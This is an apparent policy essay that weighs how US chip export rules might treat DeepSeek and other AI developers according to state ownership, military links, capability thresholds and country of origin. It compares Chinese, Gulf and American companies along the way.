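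On this record, "state-controlled" was an overstatement in March 2025 and remains one if it means that officials run the company. It would be accurate to say that the company is subject to state control whenever officials insist, but the same is true of every other AI developer in China.

### How the state can influence a private company

The Communist Party has a branch inside most large Chinese companies. Party rules call for one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to let it operate. Official figures put branches in 73 per cent of private firms in 2017. In state-owned companies, the Party committee usually discusses major decisions before the board does, while in a private company it may do little more than organise study sessions. Corporate law scholars Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found that most state-owned companies complied with a campaign to write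 a role for the Party into company charters, but only a small minority of private ones did.

A state body can also buy a tiny stake with special rights, such as the 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that came with a board seat. The state fund that invested in DeepSeek holds 0.28 per cent, too little to outvote Liang on anything, and there are no reports that it has a board seat or a veto. Still, a founder who wants the government's approval for a stock-market listing would probably listen to the fund.

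Larger sums flow through investment funds. The research firm PitchBook, cited by Lazarus, counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Such stakes can be hard to see. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has no government body among its 13 direct shareholders, but WireScreen traced the owners of those shareholders and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 per cent stake in Moonshot. The method multiplies stakes along the ownership chain, so if a city owned 40 per cent of a fund that held 10 per cent of Moonshot, the city's share would be 4 per cent.

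That total is a poor guide to who runs Moonshot. The national pension fund holds the largest part, 7.4 per cent, and the smaller parts belong to offices in cities as far apart as Shenzhen and Yangzhou. Nothing suggests that these holders act together, and the founder holds 51.8 per cent. American public pension funds also invest in start-ups through venture capital firms, and those start-ups are not usually considered state-owned.

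Government customers can influence a company more than its shareholders do. A company that earns a third of its revenue from police departments will build what they want, whoever owns it.

The last channel is China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law also requires agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, and lawyers disagree about how much it obliges a company to do. The disagreement may not matter much, because a company would have little hope of winning against the security services in a Chinese court, and regulators could ruin it without citing Article 7.

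Academics who study Chinese companies have long doubted that ownership reveals much about control. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng found that large private and state-owned firms looked alike in their subsidies, ties to officials and role in carrying out policy. The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms had belonged to state or Party bodies such as legislatures. By contrast, the economist Nicholas Lardy argued in *Markets over Mao* (2014) that private firms competing for profit, not state direction, had produced most of China's growth.

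The two findings are compatible, because a company can act independently for years until officials decide that something is important. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. A year later regulators stopped Ant's stock-market listing two days before trading was due to begin, and then made the company restructure.

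### Restricting every developer in China

The case for treating all Chinese developers alike rests on these premises:

- The Chinese state can compel any developer in China to help its armed forces or intelligence services.
- American officials can't tell in advance which developers it will compel, and may not find out afterwards.
- Military use of advanced chips would do more harm than the United States suffers by losing sales and influence.

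The first two are well supported, so most of the disagreement is about the third. People who reject it point out that a blanket rule gives Chinese companies no reason to behave well, since a developer that turns down an army contract gets no more chips than one that accepts it. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai add in a 2022 article that suspicion can reinforce itself. As the Party reaches further into private companies, foreign governments treat them all as arms of the state, which gives Beijing more reason to tighten its control. The travel limits fit that pattern.

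Supporters can reply that good behaviour offers little assurance if an order from the security services can end it overnight. This argument is strong for the most powerful chips, which remain useful for years after a sale, but much weaker for products that a supplier can cut off quickly, such as access to a cloud service.

A blanket rule also gives companies a reason to leave China. Manus went to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. Beijing now makes this harder. Lazarus reports that the deal alarmed officials, who then told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission. A developer that has moved its managers, engineers and computers out of China has escaped most of the compulsion that justified the rule, so there is little reason to keep restricting it. Changing only a registered address does not reduce that compulsion, so BIS could check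 where senior staff live and work, which is more revealing than where the company has its headquarters.

A test based on a company's location also risks discrimination. The test does not consider ethnicity, but a nervous seller may turn away a Californian start-up because its founder was born in Wuhan. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. BIS could reduce the risk by telling sellers that a founder's birthplace is not a warning sign.

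### Restricting developers with state or military links

The alternative is to restrict only companies with a proven link and keep trading with the rest. Its supporters assume that most Chinese developers would rather serve civilian customers, that the threat of losing American chips would keep them away from military work, and that officials can detect such work often enough to make the threat credible.

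Whether conditional access to American chips deters a developer from military work depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose an army contract would earn a developer 100 million yuan, and it would lose chip access worth 1 billion if caught. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 million and the developer should take the contract. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is 200 million and it should refuse. The break-even point is 10 per cent. Under a blanket ban, the developer has no access to lose, so it would take the contract however good the detection was. The calculation applies only if the company is free to decline, so conditional access would not deter work that the army can order it to do.

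Even with fairly good intelligence, officials would often make mistakes about which companies work for the military. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Chinese AI companies, 100 work for the military. Officials identify 70 of those but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other 900. They would restrict 160 companies, 90 of which do no military work, while 30 military suppliers would keep buying chips.

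The Pentagon made such an error in January 2021, when it added the phone maker Xiaomi to its list of Chinese military companies, partly because Xiaomi's founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs. Xiaomi sued, a judge found the evidence inadequate, and the Pentagon removed the company that May. The list now has 188 entries (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject their inclusion (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). Their denials are weak evidence, but Xiaomi's case is a reason not to dismiss them.

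A test based on state links is also easy to evade by restructuring. A ministry that owns 10 per cent of a developer can sell its shares and sign a service contract instead, or invest through a chain of funds, as the government bodies behind Moonshot do. WireScreen proposes asking who holds the economic interest, who holds the vote and which legal entity the stake sits in. WireScreen profits from selling this information, but its questions are better than asking whether a company is private. At DeepSeek, the answers would show that state investors have about 5 per cent of the economic interest and almost no votes, but they would not reveal the passport rules.

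Supporters of tests for state or military links can answer that no rule catches everyone, and that companies can appeal against mistakes, as Xiaomi did. This is reasonable when a mistake can be reversed. The Pentagon can stop buying from a company and start again later, and a government can let investors back in, but nobody can recall 20,000 chips once they are in Shanghai. These tests therefore suit procurement and investment better than chip exports.

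### Restricting by use or capability

Some people think export conditions should ignore who owns a developer. They argue that a surveillance system does the same harm whether a ministry or a private company runs it, and that a private laboratory can build a dangerous model as easily as a state one. They would have the United States restrict certain uses, or any computing cluster or model above a certain power.

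BIS already restricts some companies for what they might do with chips. It listed Megaspeed over the risk of diversion and did not need to show that any state owned the company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the listing also gives "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies. BIS must track such names because a restricted business can operate under another.

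Officials can rarely see how a buyer uses its chips. To check a buyer's promise not to do military work, inspectors would have to read its contracts and logs. BIS could not do that in Shanghai, and many operators in friendly countries would refuse.

Capability is easier to measure but hard to turn into a good threshold. The diffusion rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. A rule with that threshold would not have covered V3, the model behind R1, which alarmed Washington more than any other Chinese model.

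Limits on computing clusters work better, because large clusters are hard to hide and developers need them both to train models and to run them. A single rule for every owner would also be easier to defend to Indonesia or the European Union than a rule aimed at China. But American officials would have to audit French and Japanese companies that pose little danger, and probably American ones too. Supporters of a single rule could reasonably accept lighter checks where a government already audits companies well. The rule would then depend partly on the buyer's country, which a workable system probably cannot ignore entirely.

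### State control in the Gulf

G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, have closer ties to their governments than DeepSeek has to China's. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its investors have included the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the American firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in April 2024. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. A rule that denied chips to developers because they were state-controlled would apply more clearly to these two companies than to DeepSeek.

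Washington asked both developers to distance themselves from China, not to become independent of their rulers. G42 had used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee urged the Commerce Department to consider restricting it over alleged ties to Chinese military suppliers, which G42 denied. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm with links to Sheikh Tahnoon, took over its China fund, so some of the holdings may have stayed with firms linked to him. As part of its deal with Microsoft, G42 made binding security commitments in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

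Humain was founded after these disputes and had fewer Chinese ties to cut. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Other parts of the Saudi state have been less careful. In 2024 a venture fund of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in Zhipu, months before BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List.

State control can even make such promises easier to enforce. Sheikh Tahnoon could order G42 to remove Huawei's servers, and Washington could hold one person responsible if they stayed. The UAE also depends on American weapons and chips and is not preparing for a war with the United States. These are sensible grounds for treating G42 and DeepSeek differently, but they concern which state is in charge much more than whether one is.

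They also leave out what a friendly state might do to its own people or its neighbours. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, a spying tool of the Emirati government. The app's makers denied it. An objection to DeepSeek over privacy and state surveillance would apply here too. The requirement that G42 become an American company by April 2027 may partly address it, but American ownership would not stop an Emirati ministry from demanding data held in Abu Dhabi.

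### The same standard for American developers

Several American developers have state investors and military customers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If these companies were Chinese, such contracts would be good grounds for BIS to treat them as military end users.

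OpenAI asked for more government support in the same document that criticised DeepSeek. OpenAI's Lehane supported a sovereign wealth fund, government guarantees and tax credits to finance American AI infrastructure. He also supported faster security clearances and custom models trained on classified data. A Chinese official could fairly describe a company that received all of this as state-subsidised.

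The US government also owns shares in a chipmaker. In August 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for just under 10 per cent of Intel, about twice the share that the Chinese state has in DeepSeek. The US government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

| Company | Who controls it | State money | Treatment under US chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 5 per cent, mostly without votes | Needs a licence because it is in China |
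| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2 per cent | Government bodies 4.9 per cent, Tsinghua University 3.5 per cent | Needs a licence and is on the Entity List |
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon, as chairman | Mubadala is an investor | No licence needed until April 2027 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | Its founder is a state fund | Needs a licence and has received approvals |
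| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | MGX is an investor | No licence needed in the United States or the UAE |

The table does not support a rule based on state money or state control. The companies that BIS treats most strictly have some of the smallest state holdings. A rule based on the developer's country and that country's relations with Washington fits the table much better.

American law can compel companies too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US courts order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate, under oath, that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. But American companies can refuse in public and sometimes win. In 2016 Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock a murderer's phone, and the government dropped the case after finding another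 way in. No Chinese developer has openly fought a similar order and prospered.

That difference justifies more suspicion of DeepSeek than of Microsoft, at least for anyone who trusts American courts. A French or Malaysian minister may trust them less, particularly to protect foreigners' data. American diplomats who ask such a minister to exclude DeepSeek would do better to talk about courts and legal remedies than about state subsidies, which both China and the United States provide.
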